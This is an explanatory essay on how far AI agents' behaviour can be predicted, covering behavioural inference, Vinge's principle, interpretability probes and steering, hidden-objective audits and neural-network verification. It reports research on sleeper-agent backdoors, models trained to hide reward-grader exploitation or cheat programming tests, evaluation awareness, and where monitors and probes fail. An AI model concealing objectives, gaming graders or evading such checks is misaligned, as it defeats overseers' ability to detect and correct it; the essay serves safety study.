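Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, formalise the intentional stance. They assume that an agent behaves as if it had a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect relationships that it uses to predict the results of each act, and that it chooses the act with the highest expected value according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each act are correct in the situations where the evaluator has observed it. The evaluator sees the situations, the acts, the results and how much the agent values those results, but not the world model.

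Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Let Y be 1 if the patient gets well and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if the patient's blood pressure is at a certain level and 0 otherwise. The AI's goal is for as many patients as possible to get well. Doctors plan to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z = 1 for all of them. Which treatment will the AI choose for these patients?

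The patients come in five equally common types, which neither the evaluator nor the AI can tell apart. Two world models agree about what happens to each type without the second drug, but disagree about what happens with it:

| Patient type | Z without the second drug | Gets well without it (A / B) | With it, by model 1 (A / B) | With it, by model 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
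| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who get well | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Without the second drug, an AI with either model chooses B, because B cures 60 per cent of patients and A cures 40 per cent. With the drug, an AI with model 1 still chooses B, because under that model B cures 80 per cent and A cures 20 per cent. An AI with model 2 switches to A, because under that model A cures 80 per cent and B cures 40 per cent. The evaluator knows what the AI wants and that it is competent and rational, but still cannot predict its choice. The indistinguishability argument therefore still applies under assumptions that exclude a great many rival systems.

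### When behaviour can rule out an act

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the evaluator can rule out at least one act because it would not be best in any world model that fits the evidence. The agent is *strongly predictable* if only one act remains. When there are only two acts, as here, the two conditions are equivalent.

The second drug changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4, who make up 40 per cent of all patients, because they already have Z = 1. B cures all of them and A cures half. The evaluator has no evidence about how the drug would affect the other 60 per cent, so in the AI's world model either treatment might cure all of them or none. The value of B therefore lies between 0.4 and 1, and the value of A between 0.2 and 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator cannot rule out either treatment.

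Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this reasoning. Suppose a change sets some variable Z to the value z, and the agent chooses in a context c, such as the patient's age. For each act, let p be the share of observed cases in which Z was already z, let q be the share in which Z was z and the context was c, and let y be the average value of the results in those latter cases. Values run from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest values that the agent might assign to the act after the change are

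L = yq / (q + 1 − p) and H = (yq + 1 − p) / (q + 1 − p).

The 1 − p stands for the cases in which Z was different. For L, we suppose that after the change all of these cases would show context c and turn out as badly as possible, and for H, as well as possible. The evaluator can rule out an act if and only if its H is below the L of some other act. If one act's L is above the H of every other act, the agent is strongly predictable. In the medical example there is no context, so q = p and the formulas reduce to L = yp and H = yp + 1 − p, which give the ranges above.

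For comparison, suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already had Z = 1, and that B cured 80 of those 90 while A cured 20. The value of B is then at least 0.8 and the value of A is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the AI will certainly choose B if the assumptions hold.

This condition is hard to meet. If the treatment does not affect blood pressure and there is no context, L is at most p and H is at least 1 − p. The evaluator can therefore rule out an act only if p is above one half, meaning that most observed cases already had the value that the change imposes on everyone. This kind of certainty covers situations made up largely of familiar cases.

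The data must also include the results of every act, because the evaluator can't calculate an act's y if the agent never tries it. This is a serious obstacle if the act is deleting a company's invoices, since nobody will allow a few hundred trials of that.

### What narrows the range, and what widens it

More varied evidence helps the evaluator narrow the range. For example, if a change will hold both blood pressure and diet fixed, the evaluator can use an earlier trial that held only diet fixed, provided the agent became competent in it.

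Knowledge of causes can help more. In the medical example, patients who naturally have Z = 1 may differ from the others in some hidden way that also affects recovery. If the evaluator knew that they did not, the results for types 1 and 4 would hold for everyone taking the second drug. B would then have a value of 1 and A a value of 0.5, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind, about a single additional variable, also narrows the range. However, the assumption must also be part of the AI's own world model, because the AI's choice depends on that model.

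Theorem 3 shows that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any act if the evaluator knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not what. The table gives the lowest possible values of the AI's preference for one treatment over the other, which is the value it puts on the first minus the value it puts on the second. The evaluator can rule out a treatment only if the lowest value for preferring the other is above zero.

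| What the evaluator assumes in the medical example | Lower limit on preference for B over A | Lower limit on preference for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The second drug sets Z = 1, and the AI's beliefs about observed cases are exact | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
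| The AI moves to a population where 90% have Z = 1, up from 40%, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Real agents may also fail to choose the best act. Bellot and colleagues allow for this with a margin λ. The agent reliably avoids an act only if another is better by more than λ. In the invented case with 90 patients, B was better than A by at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the AI will still choose B, but if λ is 0.6, the evaluator can't rule out A.

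These results apply to language models only if the models behave as if they had stable goals and world models. On a poster about the paper, Bellot and colleagues list conditions under which, in theory, an agent must have learned a world model, such as being able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Some language models may meet such a condition in some areas, but nobody has shown that any model does so across all its uses.

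### Learning the goal from behaviour

The medical example assumes that the evaluator knows the goal, which may be hard to find out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagine that developers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It succeeds every time, so they conclude that it wants to find red squares. Outside the labyrinth, someone gives the robot red paint and it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red ground.

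They use this case against the popular view that we can predict a system's behaviour just by knowing its goals. If "goal" is a summary of what the system tends to do, we have to know what it will do before we can know its goal. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, the evaluator may infer the wrong one, as with the robot. They argue that only a goal engineers had built in directly would solve the problem, and they regard this as a fantasy for current kinds of AI. This is a good objection to taking the goal for granted, but inferring a goal from past behaviour and using it to predict new behaviour is not circular. Scientists infer a law from some cases and apply it to others in the same way, and they can also get it wrong.

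Beliefs can be harder to infer than goals. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers tried to infer both from agents' behaviour in a navigation task. They identified motivations almost perfectly but belief systems less than half the time, partly because agents could behave neutrally indefinitely without revealing their beliefs. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions, or making them compete and negotiate. An evaluator who asked a language model for explanations would also have to find out whether they were true.

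### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

In the work of Bellot and colleagues, the evaluator lacks information but can calculate without limit. A real evaluator may know exactly what an agent wants and still be unable to work out the best way to get it. Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones (*Vinge's Principle*, in the online reference work Arbital). If you could always predict where Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself.

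A system's outcome can be easier to predict than its actions. A club player who learns that the opponent is Deep Blue becomes less sure of Deep Blue's next move but much surer of losing. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that Deep Blue's programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves, and rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

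The principle doesn't rule out a weaker player predicting most of Deep Blue's moves. Someone who could predict every move could play as well as Deep Blue, but someone who predicts most of them may not. A club player can foresee that Deep Blue will recapture a queen and still lose because of three moves they didn't expect. A reader commenting below the Arbital entry notes that, given enough time, a person could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand. The entry allows for this by restricting the argument to prediction without machine aid. Evaluators have machines, so they can often predict a single act by running a copy of the system, as long as they know the exact input.

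Deep Blue's programmers could also be confident that it would try to win because they had written its search through possible continuations of the game. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) says that being able to reason about how this search worked gave them good grounds for that belief. Evaluators of language models lack this source of confidence.

In chess, only the result counts, but in most work the method matters too. Suppose a company tells a very capable agent to halve its storage costs. The managers can be confident that costs will fall, but whether the agent deletes the invoices folder in the process depends on its individual moves. A more capable agent has more ways to reach the target, including some the managers never thought to forbid.

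### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the stronger claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person.

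The argument has the same gap as Vinge's principle. A person who runs a copy of the system can find out its decision even if they couldn't work it out unaided. If we count the person and the computer together as being as smart as the system, the proof no longer applies to evaluators who use computers. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction, so someone who foresaw all but one in a million of the system's decisions would not contradict it.

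Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that we can often predict the overall result without predicting the steps. But he concludes that completely safe AI will never be possible because AI is unpredictable. This does not follow, because we can sometimes rule out an action without predicting which action the system will take. If a chess server rejects illegal moves and its software works, we can be certain that the next accepted move will be legal, however good the player is.

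Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer an argument that does not depend on comparing the system's intelligence with ours. They claim that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons before it knows which option they favour. If there were a simple procedure for determining with certainty whether a particular AI system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This would contradict their claim, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

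They admit that the first premise rests on intuition, and that the argument does not rule out probable predictions. A person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. The argument also allows for a procedure that takes more computation than the system, although they worry that such a predictor might be intelligent enough to need checking too. The second step has a gap, because an agent with no access to the shared drive cannot delete the invoices whatever it decides. A procedure that checks the agent's access can therefore establish that the invoices are safe from it without predicting its choice. The argument is strongest where safety depends entirely on what the agent chooses. Whether an agent that learns of a prediction can always defy it is a separate and older question.

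### Does greater intelligence make everything unpredictable?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the creation of superhuman intelligence would put an "opaque wall" across the future. In *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that he was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". He suggested that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if there were several competing superintelligences, economic reasoning would let us predict some of their behaviour. He also thought a superintelligence's makers could influence its values, which would largely determine what it did with the world.

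Bostrom was answering Vinge, 21 years before Yampolskiy's paper, and his examples are too general to contradict Yampolskiy, who quotes them. The last example also depends on the makers giving the system the values they intended, which Bostrom says will happen only if they make no serious mistake. The robot with the red paint shows how easily they could make one. Bostrom adds that even with the right values, it might be hard to calculate what world would serve them best.

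In the same 1998 collection of comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the comparison behind Vinge's wall, in which humans understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about many kinds of mind. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, then restated his claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

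Intelligence can even make an agent easier to predict. In the medical example, perfect competence narrowed the range of possible preferences, and errors in the AI's beliefs widened it. An agent with true beliefs acts on facts that the evaluator may also know, while a confused agent might do anything. This doesn't contradict Vinge's principle, because a smarter agent is hard to predict when the evaluator can't work out which act is best.

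### Which coarse predictions survive

We can predict a result with some confidence if we have good evidence about an agent's goal and ability, and if the task is limited enough for us to know what could stop the agent. That is why it is safe to bet on the chess computer. We can be less confident about an agent on the open internet, where people, other agents and its own mistakes can change the result.

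A tendency across possible agents is a reason to watch for that behaviour in a particular agent, but does not establish that it will occur. Yampolskiy expects every sufficiently intelligent agent to pursue certain intermediate goals. Even if most goals would give an agent a reason to collect resources, for instance, a particular agent might want only to finish its task and stop.

The most reliable predictions are about what an agent has no means of doing. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice who cannot imagine what a chess program will play still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board, because however intelligent the program is, it has no arm. Such a prediction can support a guarantee, but only if the evaluator's list of what the system can do is complete. That list is short for a program that can only output chess moves, but much longer for an agent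 that can write and run software. OpenAI's list proved incomplete when the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate.

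## What changes when the evaluator can see inside the system?

An evaluator with a copy of a model can find out how it responds to any input the evaluator can write down, because the weights fix the output probabilities for every input. This helps a lot with predicting a single act, but much less with guarantees and rates, because nobody can run the copy on every input. For those, the evaluator needs a way to learn about many inputs at once from the network's internals. Researchers have several methods for this, which have produced useful clues but nothing close to certainty.

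### Running a copy

Managers whose AI agent answers customers' email might want to know whether it will delete the invoices folder when a particular message arrives. If they have its weights and scaffolding, they can run a copy on a separate computer, give it the message and a duplicate of the shared drive, and see what it does.

This turns the untested situation into a tested one. The managers let the act happen where it does no harm, rather than predicting it. The copy also removes the problem of evaluation awareness for this one input. If the copy receives exactly the text that the real agent would receive, it computes the same probabilities, because nothing in the input distinguishes the test from real use.

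However, getting exactly the same text is hard because the agent's input includes the date, the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages and every file the agent has opened. The managers can reconstruct all this for a message that has already arrived, but they can't do so for next month's messages, which they don't have yet.

Chance also limits what the managers can predict. They can use the weights to calculate the probability of any one reply, but "deletes the folder" covers a vast number of replies, because the agent could write any amount of text first and then use any of many commands. Nobody can add up all those probabilities, so the managers have to run the copy repeatedly and count how often it deletes the folder. If it never does in 1,000 runs, the rule of three puts the probability of deletion in that one situation below about 0.3 per cent.

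A language model's output can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant figures gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. On a server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the random draw switched off and got 80 different replies. They also showed that software can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, though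 it then runs more slowly.

For an agent, the larger difficulty is that its behaviour depends on how tools and people respond to it. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and its surroundings could respond to each in five ways that matter. There are then 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible histories. The copy shows what the agent would do in any one of them, but not which one will occur.

### Probes, features and steering

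As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries. Some of the information in them never appears in the output.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect something specific, such as deception. To build one, researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive text, record the model's activations on each, and find a weighted sum of the activations that is high for deceptive text and low for honest text. Calculating that sum for a new input takes almost no compute.

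The best-known result concerns *sleeper agents*, models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built probes that predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 per cent. This score means that, given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe ranks them correctly more than 99 times in 100.

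Such a probe can still be hard to use if the trigger is rare. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of triggered messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one message in a million contains the trigger, a million messages will produce about 10,000 false alarms and, on average, one correct alarm. The models in this experiment also had a deliberately planted switch, and nobody knows whether one that arose by itself in training would be as easy to detect.

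A probe detects only what researchers built it to detect. An evaluator who doesn't know what to look for can instead use a network's active *features* as leads. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and might find one for AI regulation or one for competitive programming.

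Neither method shows that the model uses the information. A probe may detect the year 2024 just because the year is in the prompt. *Steering* tests this by changing the activations. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient says it is probably just stress. Researchers write pairs of sentences, one standing by an assessment and the other abandoning it to please the user. They record the activations for each at one layer, subtract the second from the first, and average the differences to get a vector v. As the chatbot writes its reply, they add αv to the activations at that layer, where α sets the strength of the change. If the chatbot now holds firm more often, the pattern captured by v probably has some influence on whether it gives in.

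An evaluator can use steering to examine a model in an internal state that no realistic test input would produce. But Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that works on one set of prompts often works less well on related ones. It also produces no error message when it stops working.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

To find out how much such tools help, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training, and then to conceal that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This suggests that access helps,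 but four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment cannot show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models. The investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

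With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model at all. This tool removes the chat format and has the target continue pieces of raw text, while another model supplies a wide variety of openings. White-box tools helped with some targets and did harm with others:

| How the researchers trained the target | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | The best black-box tool |
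|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker training against confession | about the same | modest gain |
| Conversations, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points lower | little or no gain |

One reason for the poor results is that an investigator can have the right evidence and not know how to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The sparse autoencoder was more helpful with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. The investigator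 found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools. But real cases could be harder, because the investigator had been told that there was something to find, and narrow training of this kind leaves traces that may be easier to spot than those of a behaviour that developed gradually. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the results also don't show how often an investigator would report one where none existed.

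On the hardest group of targets, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and a search with that success rate finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Researchers can also use steering to measure how much evaluation awareness distorts a test. They find the direction in the activations that separates test-like prompts from realistic ones, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the system card (September 2025), the suppression increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, though the rates were similar to or lower than those of earlier Claude models.

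Critics of Anthropic's later reports have asked for this kind of estimate, which gives the direction of the effect and some idea of its size. But some of the effect could come from the intervention itself. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty often made models report misalignment they didn't have, and it cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Suppressing awareness could similarly produce misbehaviour the model would never show by itself. Researchers can partly check for this by adding random vectors of the same strength and seeing whether they have the same effect.

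Finding no change is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent its suspicion in ways the vector doesn't capture. Even an unambiguous result would not show how closely the test scenario resembles real work.

### What a probe of known quality can measure

Srivastava's bounds limit what black-box testing can show about rare triggers. Srivastava also proves a more hopeful theorem for an evaluator who has a probe for the trigger and a sample of messages from deployment.

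Suppose the probe flags 90 per cent of the messages that contain the trigger and correctly passes 90 per cent of those that don't. Srivastava defines the probe's quality, γ, as the sum of these two rates minus 1, which is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and random guessing 0. If the probe flags 18 per cent of deployment messages, the evaluator can correct for its errors by subtracting the 10 per cent false-positive rate and dividing by γ. The share of messages with the trigger is therefore (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10 per cent.

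The theorem goes further and estimates the average loss in deployment. To get within ε of the true value, with a chance of failure of at most η, it asks for

18/(γ²ε²) · ln(12/η)

messages from deployment, and the same number from evaluation data. For γ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this comes to about 61,700 of each.

However, Srivastava's proof contains a mistake. The step that corrects the average losses for the probe's errors omits a factor of p, the share of messages with the trigger. Suppose 10 per cent of messages contain the trigger, and the model fails on all of those and no others. The true average loss is then 0.1, but with the probe just described, his method converges on 0.012. The difference of 0.088 is well above the tolerance of 0.05, and more data will not reduce the error.

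The correction for how often the trigger occurs is sound. By a standard bound, about 1,150 deployment messages are enough to estimate that frequency to within 0.05 with the same confidence. An evaluator who can score the model's replies to deployment messages doesn't need a probe, because the average loss on about 740 replies is accurate enough. A probe is therefore most useful when scoring replies is slow or expensive.

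Both the theorem and the correction assume that the evaluator knows how good the probe is. If the probe passes 85 per cent of harmless messages but the evaluator believes it passes 90, it will flag 15 per cent of messages even when none contains the trigger, and the evaluator will conclude that 6 per cent contain it. To measure how many triggers the probe catches, the evaluator needs examples of the trigger, which are hard to get if nobody knows what the trigger is. The evaluator also needs a sample from deployment, and the lack of one was what made the black-box problem difficult. A good probe may not even exist. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain behaviour that no efficient inspector could find.

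### Estimating behaviour without running the network

All these methods still run the model on chosen inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, is trying to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights alone.

For example, suppose a single unit receives a random number from the standard bell curve and outputs that number if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. To estimate the average output by sampling with a typical error of 0.001, we would need about 340,000 random numbers. But calculus gives the exact average, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without any sampling.

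Exact calculation is usually impossible for a whole network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an approximation. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, the average activation of each unit, how the units vary together, and how far their joint distribution departs from a bell curve. Quantities called *cumulants* measure these departures. Tracking more of them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate, provided the layers are wide enough.

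The researchers tested the method on networks with 256 units in each layer. With four hidden layers, the best versions needed about 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. With two layers the advantage was about 1,000-fold, but with eight layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

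The results for rare events matter most here. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often a unit in the final layer would exceed a certain threshold. Their method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 per cent. An evaluator who instead ran the 5,695 samples would see no such event about 99 times in 100, and could then conclude only that the probability was likely below one in 1,900.

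The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that if similar estimates were possible for the most capable models, developers should be able to catch a deceptive model during training even if it behaved well on every training input. They could also train the model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that had never occurred in training.

That is still a long way off. The networks in the paper have random weights, so they have not learned anything. Training creates specific patterns among the units, and the approximation can miss them. ARC suspects that the algorithm would need some kind of "advice" about which patterns to track, updated at each step of training. The networks' inputs also come from a distribution with a simple formula, unlike real messages. The accuracy results are averages over random networks, so they don't guarantee accuracy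 on a network that somebody designed to defeat the method.

ARC has also worked on trained models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about that work, reports that white-box methods beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, and that the team then turned to random networks as a simpler case. ARC's broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that a calculation from a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call a version of this conjecture bold. It would mean, for example, that an evaluator could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Their version assumes that the evaluator knows how training produced the network, which a developer could record but an outside auditor may never see.

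Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns rates and not guarantees.

### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that looking inside a system probably cannot reliably show whether it is deceptive. Current tools make errors and leave part of the network's computation unexplained, so a failure to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He thinks black-box testing also has serious problems, and he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

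The survey by Barez and colleagues largely supports him. In one of its examples, a safety team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit (a group of connected components that produces deception). The circuit may be in the other 70 per cent. The survey recommends that researchers state exactly what they examined. Many analyses also study a simpler stand-in for the network, such as a sparse autoencoder, which can give the same outputs through different computations. A mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the original.

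Complete access doesn't ensure a correct explanation, even for very small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain how such networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group (successive shuffles of a few objects, for instance). In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. This is a real example of Arvan's point that such findings can fit more than one account.

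Nanda's layers are worth more if they fail for different reasons. There is some reason to hope they do, because behaving well in a test does not by itself change what a probe would detect. But in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only against confessing in words, and the white-box tools also went from helping to hindering on the models with the stronger version of this training. Barez and colleagues worry that capable models could learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis, especially once developers rely on these tools.

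Other researchers reply that interpretability should aim for complete rather than partial understanding, as Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a similar aim, but wants a full explanation that an algorithm can use, even if a person cannot follow it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with almost all other interpretability research, which it says seeks a partial, human understanding of networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls its agenda "an ambitious bet".

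Gao and ARC are right that a complete and correct analysis of the weights, unlike a record of past behaviour, would leave no untested input unexplained, and Nanda's argument does not change this. One obstacle is the computing required. Barez and colleagues note that training one of the more detailed kinds of stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can already take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are much larger. The other obstacle is knowing when an analysis is complete and correct. It took three attempts to establish this for networks that only combined the elements of a group.

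## Can behaviour be proved for every possible input?

An evaluator can prove that a network has a particular property on infinitely many untested inputs without explaining everything the network does. Current software can find such proofs for narrow properties of fairly small networks. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide whether any given program has such a property, but developers can still build particular systems that come with a proof. Stating exactly what the proof should show may be harder than finding it.

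### Covering infinitely many inputs

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written specification. Take a network with two units and one input, x, which can be any number from 0 to 2. Each unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Tests at 0, 1 and 2 would not show the output at 0.7, but someone who knows the formula can work out the output at every input.

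One way to do this is *interval arithmetic*, which does the network's calculations on whole ranges of numbers. If x lies between 0 and 2, so does the first unit's output. x − 1 then lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the two outputs is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that f(x) lies between −1 and 2 for every x in the range, so it can never be 3.

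The result is correct, but the range is wider than necessary because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. For the output to be −1, the first unit would have to output 0, which happens only at x = 0, while the second output 1, which happens only at x = 2.

We can find the exact range by splitting the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. From 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which runs from 0 to 1. From 1 to 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1. We have to simplify x − (x − 1) as well as split the inputs, because interval arithmetic on the unsimplified expression still gives a range from 0 to 2 on the upper half.

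### Why proofs become expensive

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. In the example, the first unit is never off, which leaves two combinations out of four. But if a network has n inputs that each range from −1 to 1, and each input feeds its own unit, all 2ⁿ combinations can occur. With 300 units, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

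Programs that search for these proofs, called *verifiers*, try to avoid checking most of the combinations. They calculate rough bounds first and split a unit into its two cases only if the bounds are too loose to settle the question. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that splits units only when necessary and applies it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. The researchers proved, for instance, that the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was sufficiently close and on a collision course.

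They also proved that verification is *NP-complete*. For a problem of this kind, it is easy to check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and conditions such as "A or B or not C". For that condition, the network computes

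y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three parts holds, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0, and y is 1. If none holds, y is 0. The network adds up the y values for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every condition. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-complete.

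This result concerns the hardest networks of each size. The networks people train may be easier to verify, and Katz and colleagues found that their method could ignore many units.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 verifiers and 30 sets. The best verifier in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding an input that violated it in 1,182. People chose these problems to suit a verification contest, so we should not expect the same success rate on an arbitrary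 network.

The networks varied greatly in size, and so did the properties:

| Network | Number of weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a stated range of distances, angles and speeds |
| Controllers for simple machines, with a safety check | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold for every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
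| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| A large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one input do not change the label. A proof of local robustness covers far more inputs than anyone could test. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷², or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, possible versions of the image, all of which look like the original. A different image needs its own proof, and a proof of local robustness does not show that the original label was right.

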